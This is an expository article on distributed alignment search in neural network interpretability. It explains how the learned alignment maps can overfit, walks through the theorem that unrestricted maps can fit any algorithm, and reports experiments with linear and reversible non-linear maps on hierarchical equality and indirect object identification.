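# Controls against overfitting in distributed alignment search

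## How distributed alignment search works and how it can overfit

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a tool for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. A researcher starts with a guess about the algorithm, for instance that the network checks whether two objects are equal and uses the answer in a later step. The researcher then trains a map that picks out the part of the network's internal activity supposed to hold that intermediate answer, overwrites that part, and sees whether the output changes as it should if the guess is right.

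DAS trains the map to make this same check succeed, so the map can overfit. A model overfits when it matches its training data for reasons that have little to do with what the researcher wanted to learn. In DAS, a high score may then reflect the power of the map more than the workings of the network. Researchers have tried several safeguards: keeping the map linear, letting it change only a small part of the activity, running it on untrained networks, giving it a false target, and testing it on data not used to train it.

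### The algorithm and the swap

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. The high-level algorithm, which is the researcher's guess, is much smaller. It is a causal graph with input variables, intermediate variables and an output variable, and a rule for computing each variable from the ones that feed into it. For the logical "and" of two truth values p and q, one such graph copies p into a variable V1, copies q into a variable V2, and outputs True when both are True.

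Comparing outputs cannot distinguish algorithms that give the same output on every input but compute it differently. Causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS, instead compares the network and the algorithm under interventions. DAS uses the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs, a base and a source. In the algorithm, the researcher runs the source, records the value of one intermediate variable, then runs the base with that variable set to the recorded value. For example, suppose the algorithm computes "and", the base is (False, True), and the source is (True, True). The base alone gives False. Taking V1 from the source makes both variables True, so the output becomes True.

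The researcher does the same in the network, replacing part of the base input's activation with the same part of the source input's activation and then running the remaining layers as usual. Interpretability researchers also call this activation patching. If the network implements the algorithm and the researcher has swapped the right part, the network's output should match the algorithm's for every base and source.

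The label is the algorithm's answer after the swap. A base, a source and their label make up a counterfactual pair, and researchers can generate as many pairs as they need because the algorithm is an ordinary program. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that someone writes this program before studying the network that supposedly implements it. The labels therefore reflect a hypothesis about how the network works.

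### Learning where to swap

The researcher must choose which part of the activation to swap. Earlier work assigned each variable its own group of neurons and searched through the possible groups by brute force. But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use one neuron for several purposes, so DAS represents the activations in new coordinates. An alignment map is an invertible function that turns a layer's d activations into d new numbers, and the researcher assigns k of these to the variable. To make the swap, the researcher maps the base and source activations into the new coordinates, replaces the base's k numbers with the source's, and applies the inverse map to the result.

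Geiger and colleagues use an orthogonal matrix R as the map, which rotates the space of activations (and may reflect it) without stretching it. For a single variable the three steps collapse into one line:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are the two activations, and P is the projection onto the learned subspace, which the k coordinates span. If M is the matrix that keeps those k coordinates and sets the others to zero, then P = RᵀMR. The swap takes the difference between source and base, keeps only the part that lies in the subspace, and adds it to the base, so the part of the base outside the subspace doesn't change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) write out the case k = 1 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, where the swap moves the base along a single direction until its position on that direction equals the source's.

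Under this formula, two rotations that pick out the same subspace produce the same swap, so training for one variable amounts to choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. That choice has k(d − k) free parameters.

Gradient descent makes the choice. For each counterfactual pair, the swap yields a new activation, the later layers turn it into probabilities for the possible outputs, and the loss is the cross-entropy between these and the algorithm's answer:

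L = − Σ log p(y | base, swap from source)

The sum runs over all training pairs, y is the label, and p is the probability that the network gives to y after the swap. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the algorithm's answer approaches 1. Training changes only the map, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen. The researcher chooses the layer and the subspace dimension k beforehand and usually tries several of each. A later variant, Boundless DAS, learns the dimension along with the map (Laird, 2024, *Distributed Alignment Search*).

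The loss depends only on outputs, not on how the swapped coordinates get their values or whether the network uses them when nobody intervenes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that DAS mostly ignores how the network's states translate into the algorithm's intermediate values and relies on the output alone.

After training, the researcher reports interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's most probable output matches the algorithm's. An IIA of 100% means complete agreement on the pairs tested, and lower values count as approximate agreement. When base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so IIA equals ordinary task accuracy (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Abstraction*). For a task with two equally frequent answers, guessing gives 50%.

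### A network with two neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network small enough to work by hand. It computes "and" on inputs written as 0 and 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the input rotated by 20°:

h1 = x1 cos 20° − x2 sin 20°

h2 = x1 sin 20° + x2 cos 20°

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and the network answers True when this is above zero. It gets all four inputs right. We want to know whether it implements the algorithm above, with V1 holding the first input and V2 the second.

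The obvious first try is to pair V1 with the first neuron. With [0,1] as the base and [1,1] as the source, the algorithm outputs True after the swap.

| Activation | First neuron | Second neuron | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base [0,1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source [1,1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with the first neuron swapped | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the first rotated coordinate swapped | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

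Swapping the first neuron gives −0.26, the wrong answer, because the first input affects both neurons and the swap changes only one. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20°, the new coordinates are the two inputs, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating the result forward again gives 0.08, the right answer. The projection formula gives the same result. The difference between source and base is (0.94, 0.34), which lies along the direction in which the network encodes its first input, so P keeps all of it. A projection onto the first neuron would keep only the first component, 0.94.

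The four inputs make sixteen base–source pairs. Undoing the 20° rotation before the swap makes the network agree with the algorithm on all sixteen. Swapping the first neuron without undoing the rotation still gives agreement on fifteen, an IIA of 94%, and the only failure is the pair in the table. But the right answer is False for twelve of the sixteen pairs, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. On the four pairs where the swap should change the answer, swapping the first neuron gives the right answer on three. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of pairs and the score that a worthless alignment would get on the same mix.

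There is next to nothing to overfit here. With d = 2 and k = 1, the map has one free number, the angle.

### Three tasks

Most of the experiments on overfitting in DAS use one of three tasks.

The hierarchical equality task comes from psychology, where researchers have used it to test reasoning about relations. The input is four objects w, x, y, z, and the answer is True when (w = x) = (y = z), meaning that both pairs are equal or both are unequal. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True and (A, B, C, C) is False. Each object is a vector of random numbers, and the network is a small three-layer feed-forward network. Geiger and colleagues compare three algorithms. The first computes both equalities and then compares them. The second computes only the left equality as a separate step. The third stores only the first object and makes all the comparisons at the end. All three solve the task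 perfectly, so only swaps can distinguish them. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the left equality comes from a source whose first two objects differ, the answer should change from True to False.

MoNLI, short for Monotonicity Natural Language Inference, is a collection of 2,678 sentence pairs that Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) built for *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. The network judges whether the first sentence in a pair entails the second, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. The sentences differ in one word, which is more general or more specific in the second. For example, if a man is talking to someone in a taxi, he is talking to someone in a car, so the first sentence entails the second. Negation reverses the direction of entailment, since people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other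 instruments. The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, and it reverses the result when they do. Geiger and colleagues test it on BERT, a language model with 768 activations at each word position. They swap activations only at the position used for the final classification.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the indirect object identification (IOI) task, with sentences generated from templates and a list of 100 English first names. In each sentence, one of two people gives the other something, and a language model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues use the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. If A and B are the two names in the order in which they first appear,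 the pattern is ABAB when A gives to B and ABBA when B gives to A. (Wang and colleagues label the names by role, so their BABA is the order written here as ABAB.) The algorithm has a single intermediate variable, the pattern, and it outputs B for ABAB and A for ABBA. The mango sentence is ABBA, so if an intervention replaces its pattern with the one from an ABAB source, the model should answer Kristi, whatever names the source contains.

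### Two ways to overfit

Researchers usually treat a successful DAS result as evidence that the model implements the hypothesised mechanism. Stanford NLP's *A Little Guide to Causal Abstraction*, a tutorial on running DAS in code, says that if a swap can be trained to produce the predicted behaviour, causally relevant information should be in the activations it changes. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which applies DAS to how language models choose pronouns, states more directly that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful variable must pass the swap test, but that passing does not make a variable faithful. The inference from a successful swap to a faithful variable can fail in two different ways.

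A map can memorise its training pairs by exploiting accidental features of their bases and sources, and its IIA then drops on new pairs. The risk depends on the number of free parameters in the map and the number of training pairs. In one of their set-ups for hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues align the left equality with 8 of 16 coordinates, which leaves 8 × 8 = 64 free parameters to fit 640,000 training pairs, far too few to memorise them on any scale. For word entailment in MoNLI, their largest subspace takes 256 of 768 coordinates, which gives 256 × 512 = 131,072 free parameters for 10,000 training pairs. A high score on the training pairs is then weak evidence, although the map may not have memorised anything, since gradient descent may find a simple solution even when the map could fit a complicated one. Geiger and colleagues generated separate test pairs for both tasks, but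 their main tables give IIA on the training data, as the best of three runs. Sutter and colleagues measure IIA on a held-out test set.

A map can also compute the algorithm's variable itself. Suppose one layer of a network for hierarchical equality holds only copies of the four objects, and later layers do all the comparing. A flexible enough map could compare the first two objects, w and x, and store the result in one coordinate and everything else about the objects in the rest. Swapping in that coordinate's value from the source input and inverting the map would produce activations for four objects whose first pair is equal or unequal, matching the source. The later layers would process these activations like any others and give the right answer. IIA would be perfect, even on pairs that weren't used to train the map, because the map would contain a general rule for comparing objects rather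 than a list of memorized cases. Yet the network has compared nothing at that layer, where the equality variable exists only in the map. Makelov and colleagues raise a related worry about swaps in linear subspaces, which is that a trained swap can create a variable rather than find one that was already there.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can match almost any network to any algorithm. They describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and its activations and is not guaranteed to work on unseen inputs. But they report that the maps they trained also worked on unseen test data, so memorisation cannot fully explain the results. They leave open why those maps generalised.

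In practice the two failures overlap, because a pair can be "new" in several ways. A map for the IOI task might learn how each of a hundred first names is represented in the activations and compute the pattern from that. It would succeed on new sentences that use the same names but fail on names that were not in its training data. Knowing which kind of new pair the researcher tested matters more than whether we call this memorising or computing.

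The safeguards address two failures, in which the map either memorises its training pairs or does the algorithm's computation itself. Testing on held-out pairs guards against memorising, and can also catch some maps that do the computation if those pairs contain new words or names. Fitting the map to a false target, an arbitrary labelling that the network is unlikely to represent, can expose either failure, depending on whether the researcher scores the map on its training pairs or on new ones. Running the search on an untrained network mainly checks for maps that do the computation, since random weights have learned nothing about the task. Small subspaces help prevent both failures, because the map has fewer free parameters to fit and can rewrite less of the activation. Keeping the map linear mainly guards against the second failure, because a rotation cannot by itself compare two objects.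 This restriction rests on the hypothesis that networks store concepts in linear subspaces of their activations.

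## The proof that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require an alignment map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that if every invertible map is allowed, then under five assumptions, any network and any algorithm that solve the same task can be aligned with an IIA of exactly 100%. This holds however the network really works.

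The theorem covers swaps between inputs, as in DAS, but not interventions that set a coordinate to an arbitrary number.

### The five assumptions

1. The inputs are countable, which means that someone could list them one after another, even if the list never ended. Finite strings of words are countable, and so are digital images.
2. No two inputs have the same activations at any layer. Mathematicians call such a function injective.
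3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some activation at that layer makes the remaining layers rank that output strictly first.
4. The network has enough neurons in a suitable order. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, a variable that depends on another sits in a later layer, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task, giving the right answer on every input.

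The fourth assumption rules out some algorithms. For example, a network with three hidden layers has too few layers for an algorithm that computes five intermediate variables in a chain, each from the one before. The algorithms that researchers test with DAS are usually much shorter.

None of the five assumptions concerns the network's method of reaching its answers.

### Building the map

Suppose the algorithm has a single intermediate variable V, and the researcher looks for it at one layer. The researcher assigns one of the new coordinates to V and leaves the others unassigned.

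The map first gives each input's activation new coordinates, each of which is enough to identify the input. The simplest way is to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write each input's number into all of its coordinates. This is possible because the inputs are countable and no two share an activation. V's coordinate then holds the number of the whole input, which determines V.

A swap then mixes the labels of two inputs. If the base is input 3 and the source is input 1, the result has a 1 in V's coordinate and a 3 in the spare ones. No real input has these coordinates, but they are enough to compute the algorithm's answer, since the source's label determines V and the base's label determines the rest.

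To finish the swap, the inverse map has to turn this combination into an activation. No real input constrains the choice, so we can pick any unused activation from which the network produces the algorithm's output. By the third assumption, there is at least one activation from which the network ranks that output strictly first. The network is continuous, so the same is true of all activations close enough to that one. These form a small ball with uncountably many points, and only countably many points are already in use. Each combination can therefore have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

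Most other activations keep their old coordinates. The labels now occupy the coordinates of a few, and Sutter and colleagues give a short procedure for assigning those activations new ones.

The later layers will now produce the algorithm's answer after every swap, because whoever built the map worked out each answer in advance.

### A lookup table for four inputs

The two-neuron network from the previous section is a numerical example of the construction. Its neurons hold a rotated copy of the inputs, and it outputs True when their sum is greater than 1.8.

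One algorithm for "and" uses a variable V that records whether the two inputs are equal. Its output is True when V is true and the first input is 1. This algorithm gives the right output for all four input pairs, but this network does not use it, since nothing in the hidden layer compares the inputs.

The inputs [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1] are numbered 1 to 4. The map sends their activations to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and the first coordinate belongs to V. Each coordinate has four possible values, so there are 16 combinations. Each cell below shows the algorithm's answer for one base and one source, followed by the activation that the inverse map returns.

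| Base | Source [0,0] | Source [0,1] | Source [1,0] | Source [1,1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | False, real | False, (−1, −1) | False, (−2, −2) | False, (−3, −3) |
| [0,1] | False, (−4, −4) | False, real | False, (−5, −5) | False, (−6, −6) |
| [1,0] | True, (5, 5) | False, (−7, −7) | False, real | True, (6, 6) |
| [1,1] | True, (7, 7) | False, (−8, −8) | False, (−9, −9) | True, real |

In the four cells marked "real", base and source are the same input, so the inverse map must return that input's own activation, and the network gives its usual answer. The other 12 combinations are new, so the inverse map can assign each one any unused pair of numbers, with a sum above 1.8 if the output should be True and a smaller sum if it should be False.

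For the base [1,0] and the source [0,0], the swap gives the coordinates (1, 3), and the inverse map returns (5, 5). The network adds these to get 10 and outputs True. The algorithm also outputs True, because the source's inputs are equal and the base's first input is 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's for the other 15 swaps too, so IIA is 100% even though the equality variable exists only in the table.

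With n inputs there are n² combinations, of which n are real, which leaves n² − n free assignments. If the layer holds m variables and the researcher may swap each from a different source, the number rises to n^(m+1) − n. For two variables and four inputs that is 60. In a realistic task such as IOI, a single sentence template with 100 names has 100 × 99 ordered pairs of names and two patterns, or 19,800 inputs, so n² − n is about 392 million.

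### What happens to a new input

Suppose we had built the table from only the first three inputs, with six free assignments, and encountered [1,1] later. Its activation, (0.60, 1.28), has no entry in the table, so the map leaves it unchanged and its coordinates are also (0.60, 1.28). Six swaps combine this input with one of the old ones. The resulting combinations aren't in the table either, so the inverse map also leaves them unchanged.

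| Base | Source | Activation after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0,0] | [1,1] | (0.60, 1) | False | False |
| [0,1] | [1,1] | (0.60, 2) | True | False |
| [1,0] | [1,1] | (0.60, 3) | True | True |
| [1,1] | [0,0] | (1, 1.28) | True | True |
| [1,1] | [0,1] | (2, 1.28) | True | False |
| [1,1] | [1,0] | (3, 1.28) | True | False |

Three of the six answers are right, but only by luck, because the answers depend on which numbers we happened to use as labels. The table was correct on all of its own inputs but contains no rule that extends to new ones.

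### Algorithms with several layers

When an algorithm's variables sit in different layers, Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time, starting from the input. A swap at an early layer produces an artificial activation, which the next layer then processes. The map at that next layer must therefore label the activations that earlier swaps can produce as well as those of real inputs. There are still only countably many activations to label, so the labelling works as before.

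The proof needs the spare coordinates because they carry forward the values of all the variables from earlier layers, and a swap never overwrites them. A swap does overwrite the coordinates that belong to variables, so without the spare ones it could erase something that the algorithm still needs. For the same reason, each layer has to keep different activations distinct, whether they come from real inputs or earlier swaps.

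### Whether inputs keep separate activations

The second assumption looks doubtful at first because many parts of a network discard information. The ReLU activation function, for example, turns every negative number into zero. If a layer kept only the final True or False, no map at that layer could recover the rest of the base input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if a transformer's weights are independent random draws from a continuous distribution, as at the start of training, then with probability 1 no two inputs have identical activations at any layer. The proof relies on the fact that each block of a transformer adds its result to its own input. If a block adds the same thing to two different activations, they stay different. If it adds different things, the sums can be equal only when one particular weight has an exact value determined by the other weights and the two activations.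 This has probability zero because the weight is drawn from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair has identical activations is also zero.

This result covers only untrained transformers, and it compares the activations at all word positions together. Many DAS experiments swap activations at a single position. Sutter and colleagues conjectured that different inputs also produce different activations at a single position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for the final activation at the last position of a prompt in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Their theorem also holds after any finite number of training steps.

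The injectivity proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough (GELU qualifies, ReLU does not), this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. A step of gradient descent also cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero, so training almost surely never reaches weights that give two prompts the same activations. An engineer can still force this to happen, for instance by giving two words the same embedding.

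Experimental results are consistent with this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several language models and found no two activations within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next word to each, and compared 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, although the activations of the worst-separated prompts can get much closer together in long contexts or under coarse rounding.

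The small network for hierarchical equality is not a transformer, and neither theorem applies to it. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a trained one and found no two with the same activation. Nine further runs with other random seeds gave the same result. In the third layer, the closest activations were about 0.0003 apart for inputs that agreed on both equalities and about 0.015 apart for inputs that disagreed. Training had pushed together the activations of inputs that the task allows the network to treat alike. The proof that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm does not depend on these distances, since a lookup table can use any difference between two activations, however small.

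### Whether every output is reachable

If the network solves the task, the activations for each input lead to that input's right answer from every layer. Barring exact ties, the third assumption can therefore fail only for outputs that are never the right answer to an unmodified input. In the IOI task, every name is the right answer to some sentence, so the assumption adds very little beyond the network solving the task.

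For other outputs, the usual worry is the softmax bottleneck. A language model scores each word by multiplying its final activation by a list of weights for that word, and it has far more words than the activation has dimensions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) showed that this limits what the model can express. According to the version of the theorem in *Sigsoftmax* (2018), the model gets the probabilities wrong in at least one context if the activation has too few dimensions compared with the rank of the matrix of true log-probabilities. But DAS only requires the right word to score highest, so the probabilities don't have to be exact.

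Even that can be impossible, as Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) show in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. If a model has four words and a final activation of two numbers, each word's weights are a point in the plane. When three of the points form a triangle around the fourth, one of the corners scores higher than the point inside whatever the activation, so the model can never choose the fourth word. Grivas and colleagues found no such words in 7 language models, including BERT and GPT-2, but found some in 13 of 143 translation models, mostly rare or garbled word fragments.

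For the layers before the last, *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that blocks of the kind used in GPT-style models can produce every possible activation. Such a block computes x + f(LN(x)), where LN rescales its input to a standard size and f is a continuous function. To reach a target y, we need an x with x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is continuous and bounded, so it maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. The paper also shows that ordinary feed-forward layers with ReLU or GELU lack this guarantee.

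### Floating-point numbers

The proof assumes countably many inputs and uncountably many activations. On a computer, both are finite. The first assumption therefore holds for the hierarchical equality task, even though its objects are vectors of real numbers and so uncountable in theory. But with finitely many activations, a coordinate can label only a limited number of inputs.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists bf16 as a common number format, with 7 bits for the digits and 8 for the exponent. With the sign bit, that allows at most 65,536 different values, so one bf16 coordinate could give a different value to each input from three IOI templates but not from four. This limit is hardly an obstacle in practice, since two coordinates together can distinguish more than 4 billion inputs, and researchers often give a variable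 hundreds of coordinates.

Rounding also makes some collisions certain. An activation of 512 bf16 numbers has 2^8192 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the possible prompts outnumber these values once prompts reach 525 words, so some prompts must share an activation at the last position. No DAS experiment uses anywhere near that many prompts.

A lookup table's dependence on exact values is a more practical problem. The same 2026 paper examines an earlier construction in which a transformer finds a position by looking for the most similar vector. It works in exact arithmetic, but after rounding to bf16, a search for position 7 finds position 6. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that activations also change with the format. In TinyLlama-1.1B, activations in two 16-bit formats are 0.002 apart at the first layer and 0.92 apart at the last. For comparison,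 Nikolaou and colleagues found prompts only 0.62 apart at the last layer of a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. A table built in one format could therefore fail in another, but researchers would not notice because they normally train and test a map in the same format.

The theorem's strongest statement, which covers infinitely many inputs, cannot be realised on a computer because computers have finite precision. But finite precision gives little protection against overfitting in an experiment with thousands or even millions of inputs.

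### Networks that fail the task

Theorem 1 covers only networks that solve the task, so it does not apply to an untrained network or to a trained one that gets some inputs wrong. This restriction is needed because the network gives its own answer in the cells marked "real" in the four-by-four table, and no map can correct that answer if it is wrong.

But those are only n of the n² cells. If the other assumptions hold, the construction still works for the other cells, even in a network that gets every input wrong. IIA over all pairs would then be 1 − 1/n, which is 75% with four inputs and 99.995% with the 19,800 inputs of one IOI template. So although the theorem excludes networks that fail the task, its proof gives no reason to expect them to have a low IIA.

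### A map that exists and a map that training finds

The map in the proof can send neighbouring activations to places far apart, whereas trainable maps are continuous. A smooth map can still hold the same table for any finite number of inputs if it is flexible enough, because in two or more dimensions a smooth invertible function can carry any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

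The theorem does not address whether gradient descent finds such a map. It did not find one when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on hierarchical equality, with the algorithm that stores the first object. They used 1,280,000 counterfactual pairs, and the map's IIA stayed below 55% even on those pairs. With only 1,000 training pairs, the same kind of map reached more than 99% on them. They conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for the complicated function in the proof. A lookup table would behave the same way, since a map of fixed size can only hold a table up to a certain length.

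The theorem also does not guarantee that a map will work on new inputs. On an untrained language model, the trained maps that worked on unseen pairs failed when the test sentences contained new names.

### Why a linear map cannot hold the table

A linear map can carry out the first step of the construction. If we project a countable set of distinct activations onto a randomly chosen direction, with probability 1 no two of them land on the same point, so a single linear coordinate is enough to identify the input.

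The lookup table let us choose the result of each swap separately. A linear map doesn't, because converting the swapped coordinates back into an activation always gives h_base + P(h_source − h_base), where P is the projection onto the chosen subspace. Choosing the subspace therefore fixes the result for every pair of base and source activations.

No choice of P works for the equality variable in the two-neuron network. With the base fixed at [1,0], the output should be True for the sources [0,0] and [1,1] and False for [0,1] and [1,0]. The activations of [0,0] and [1,1] add up to (0.60, 1.28), and so do those of [0,1] and [1,0]. Because the swap is linear and the network adds its neurons, the outputs for the first pair of sources must have the same total as the outputs for the second pair. But True requires an output above the threshold of 1.8, so the first pair must total more than 3.6 and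 the second pair at most 3.6.

In larger networks, a rotation also has far fewer free parameters than the table has entries. If the activation has 1,024 numbers and the researcher swaps half the coordinates, the subspace has 512 × 512 = 262,144 free parameters. The table for one IOI template has 392 million entries.

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem in their theorem does not arise for linear maps. The theorem does not settle which maps researchers should accept. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as part of the broader question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm.

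The argument about totals also relied on the rest of the network being linear, because the only step after the swap was adding two numbers. Most networks have non-linear layers after the swap. A linear map still cannot set the result of each swap separately, but training can search all subspaces for one where the later layers happen to give the right answers.

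## Experiments with increasingly flexible maps

Theorem 1 guarantees that a perfect map exists, but DAS has to find one by gradient descent from a limited number of counterfactual pairs. Sutter and colleagues tested how often this search succeeds. They repeated the hierarchical equality experiments of Geiger and colleagues with more flexible maps, then applied such maps to language models on the IOI task. For both tasks, they also ran the search on networks with random weights.

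### The three maps

The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so a swap exchanges whole neurons. The map needs no training, but Sutter and colleagues still have to choose the neurons for each variable. They do this greedily, adding one neuron at a time to lower the loss as much as possible. The identity map suits a network that stores each variable in separate neurons.

The orthogonal matrix is the usual map in DAS, which looks for the variable in a linear subspace.

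The non-linear map is a reversible residual network, or RevNet. *The Reversible Residual Network* (Gomez, Ren et al., 2017) introduced this design to save memory when training image classifiers. Ordinary training stores every layer's activations until the gradients have been computed, whereas a RevNet can recompute each layer's activations from the next layer's. DAS needs this invertibility to turn the swapped coordinates back into an activation.

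Each RevNet layer splits its numbers into two groups, a and b, and changes them one after the other:

a_new = a + F(b)

b_new = b + G(a_new)

F and G are small neural networks. To undo the layer, we subtract in the opposite order:

b = b_new − G(a_new)

a = a_new − F(b)

The inverse runs F and G forwards, as the original layer does, so neither has to be invertible. They can even discard information, since a and b are never lost. The width of F and G limits how complicated a function one layer can add, and each layer in a stack builds on the output of the one before. Sutter and colleagues use between one and sixteen layers.

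Both steps only shift one group of numbers by an amount that depends on the other group, so a RevNet preserves volume, as a rotation does. The RevNet's extra power comes from bending the space, which a rotation cannot do.

For hierarchical equality, the main RevNet has ten layers and an inner width of 16. If F and G each have one hidden layer, every layer of the RevNet has 2 × (8 × 16 + 16 × 8) = 512 weights, and the whole map has 5,120. A rotation that assigns 8 of the 16 coordinates to a variable has 64 free parameters.

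### A variable that exists only in the map

A RevNet can supply a variable that the network doesn't compute, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer holds two objects, w and x, and a number s that is 0 for every real input. The network's output depends only on s and is True only when s is above 0.5, so it is False for every real input. The algorithm computes one variable, V, which records whether w = x, and outputs it. If w = x in half of the inputs, the network is right half the time.

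In one RevNet layer, let a be s and b be the pair (w, x). Let F be 1 when the objects are equal and 0 otherwise, and let G always be 0. The first coordinate becomes s + F(w, x), which is 1 for equal objects and 0 for unequal ones. We assign this coordinate to V. After a swap, the inverse map subtracts F(base), so s becomes F(source) − F(base).

| Base | Source | s after the swap | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
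|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Unequal | 0 | False | False |
| Unequal | Equal | 1 | True | True |
| Equal | Unequal | −1 | False | False |
| Equal | Equal | 0 | False | True |

If the four cases are equally common, IIA is 75%, although the network never uses the objects. F does all the comparing.

The map fails when both inputs have equal objects. The coordinate is then 1 in both the base and the source, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its usual wrong answer. In any network, if the swapped coordinates contain only the variable's value, a swap between two inputs with the same value leaves the base's activation unchanged, and IIA on those pairs equals the network's ordinary accuracy. If the network is right half the time and half of the pairs share a value, IIA can be at most 75%. A higher score means that the swapped coordinates also carry other information about the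 source.

### Hierarchical equality

The network has three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Each of the four objects is a list of four random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Sutter and colleagues trained the network on about a million examples, and it reached more than 99% accuracy. For each algorithm, they then generated 1,280,000 swaps to train the maps, 10,000 for evaluation and 10,000 for testing. Each equality holds half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

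When the algorithm computes both equalities, a third of the swaps replace the left one, a third the right one, and a third both. Each equality gets 1, 2 or 8 coordinates. With 8 for each, the two equalities take up the whole layer and leave no spare coordinate, although Theorem 1 requires one. This is not a problem here because the two equalities determine the answer.

The main results include both the best and the average of ten runs. A test on 10,000 swaps has a sampling error of at most half a percentage point, so larger differences between runs come from training the map. The best run is the right measure of whether DAS can find a map at all, but a researcher who trains only one map should expect the average.

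The identity map generally did worst. The orthogonal matrix reproduced the pattern that Geiger and colleagues had found, with IIA falling substantially in the third layer, both for the algorithm with two equalities and for the one with only the left equality. The RevNet reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers. Its results give no sign that the equalities are available early in the network and gone by the third layer, which a researcher using linear maps might have concluded.

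The drop under linear maps occurs because, in the network as Sutter and colleagues define it, only a weighted sum separates the third layer from the answer. The argument about totals from the two-neuron network therefore applies again. After a linear swap of the left equality, that sum splits into one part that depends on the source and another that depends on the base. The answer should be True when the source's left equality has the same value as the base's right equality. Two sources, one with an equal left pair and one with an unequal left pair, can be combined with two bases, one with an equal right pair and one with an unequal right pair. Two of the four combinations should give True and two False, and every source and every base appears once in each group. The two True sums must then have the same total as the two False sums, which is impossible if both True sums are above the threshold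 and both False sums are not. At least one answer in four is therefore wrong, so no linear map can average more than 75% at this layer.

The RevNet overcomes this limit because its inverse can compare the source's equality with the base's and return an activation on the correct side of the threshold. But that comparison is the last step of the algorithm, which the trained network has already completed before the third layer and doesn't repeat afterward. A near-perfect IIA at the third layer therefore shows that the map can recover and compare the two equalities, not that the network still uses them.

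The distances between activations fit this account. The closest two inputs with different answers were about 0.024 apart in the first layer and 0.089 apart in the third. For inputs that differed in at least one equality, the smallest distance rose only from 0.011 to 0.015. By the third layer, then, the network separates inputs mainly by their answer, and some inputs with different equalities are comparatively close together, though a flexible map can still use the small differences between them.

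Sutter and colleagues also varied the RevNet's size. With a one-layer RevNet on the trained network's first layer, average IIA for the two equalities rose both when they widened F and G from 1 to 16 neurons and when they swapped more coordinates.

### The equality network before training

On a network with random weights, the most flexible RevNet exceeded 80% IIA for the algorithm with both equalities. This was the best of five runs, at the first layer, with 8 coordinates for each equality. A random network has learned nothing about equality, so the map must have supplied the comparison.

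The 80% is close to what we would expect from the example with three numbers. In this mix of swaps, both equalities keep their old values in 5 cases out of 12. If the map transferred only the two truth values, the network would give its own answer in those cases and be wrong in about half of them, so IIA could reach about 79%.

Memorisation cannot explain this result, because there were far more training swaps than weights in the map, and the test swaps used newly drawn random objects that a table of old objects would not cover. The map must contain a general rule for recognising equal objects, much like F in the example. Testing on new pairs would not have revealed this, because the rule works on new pairs too.

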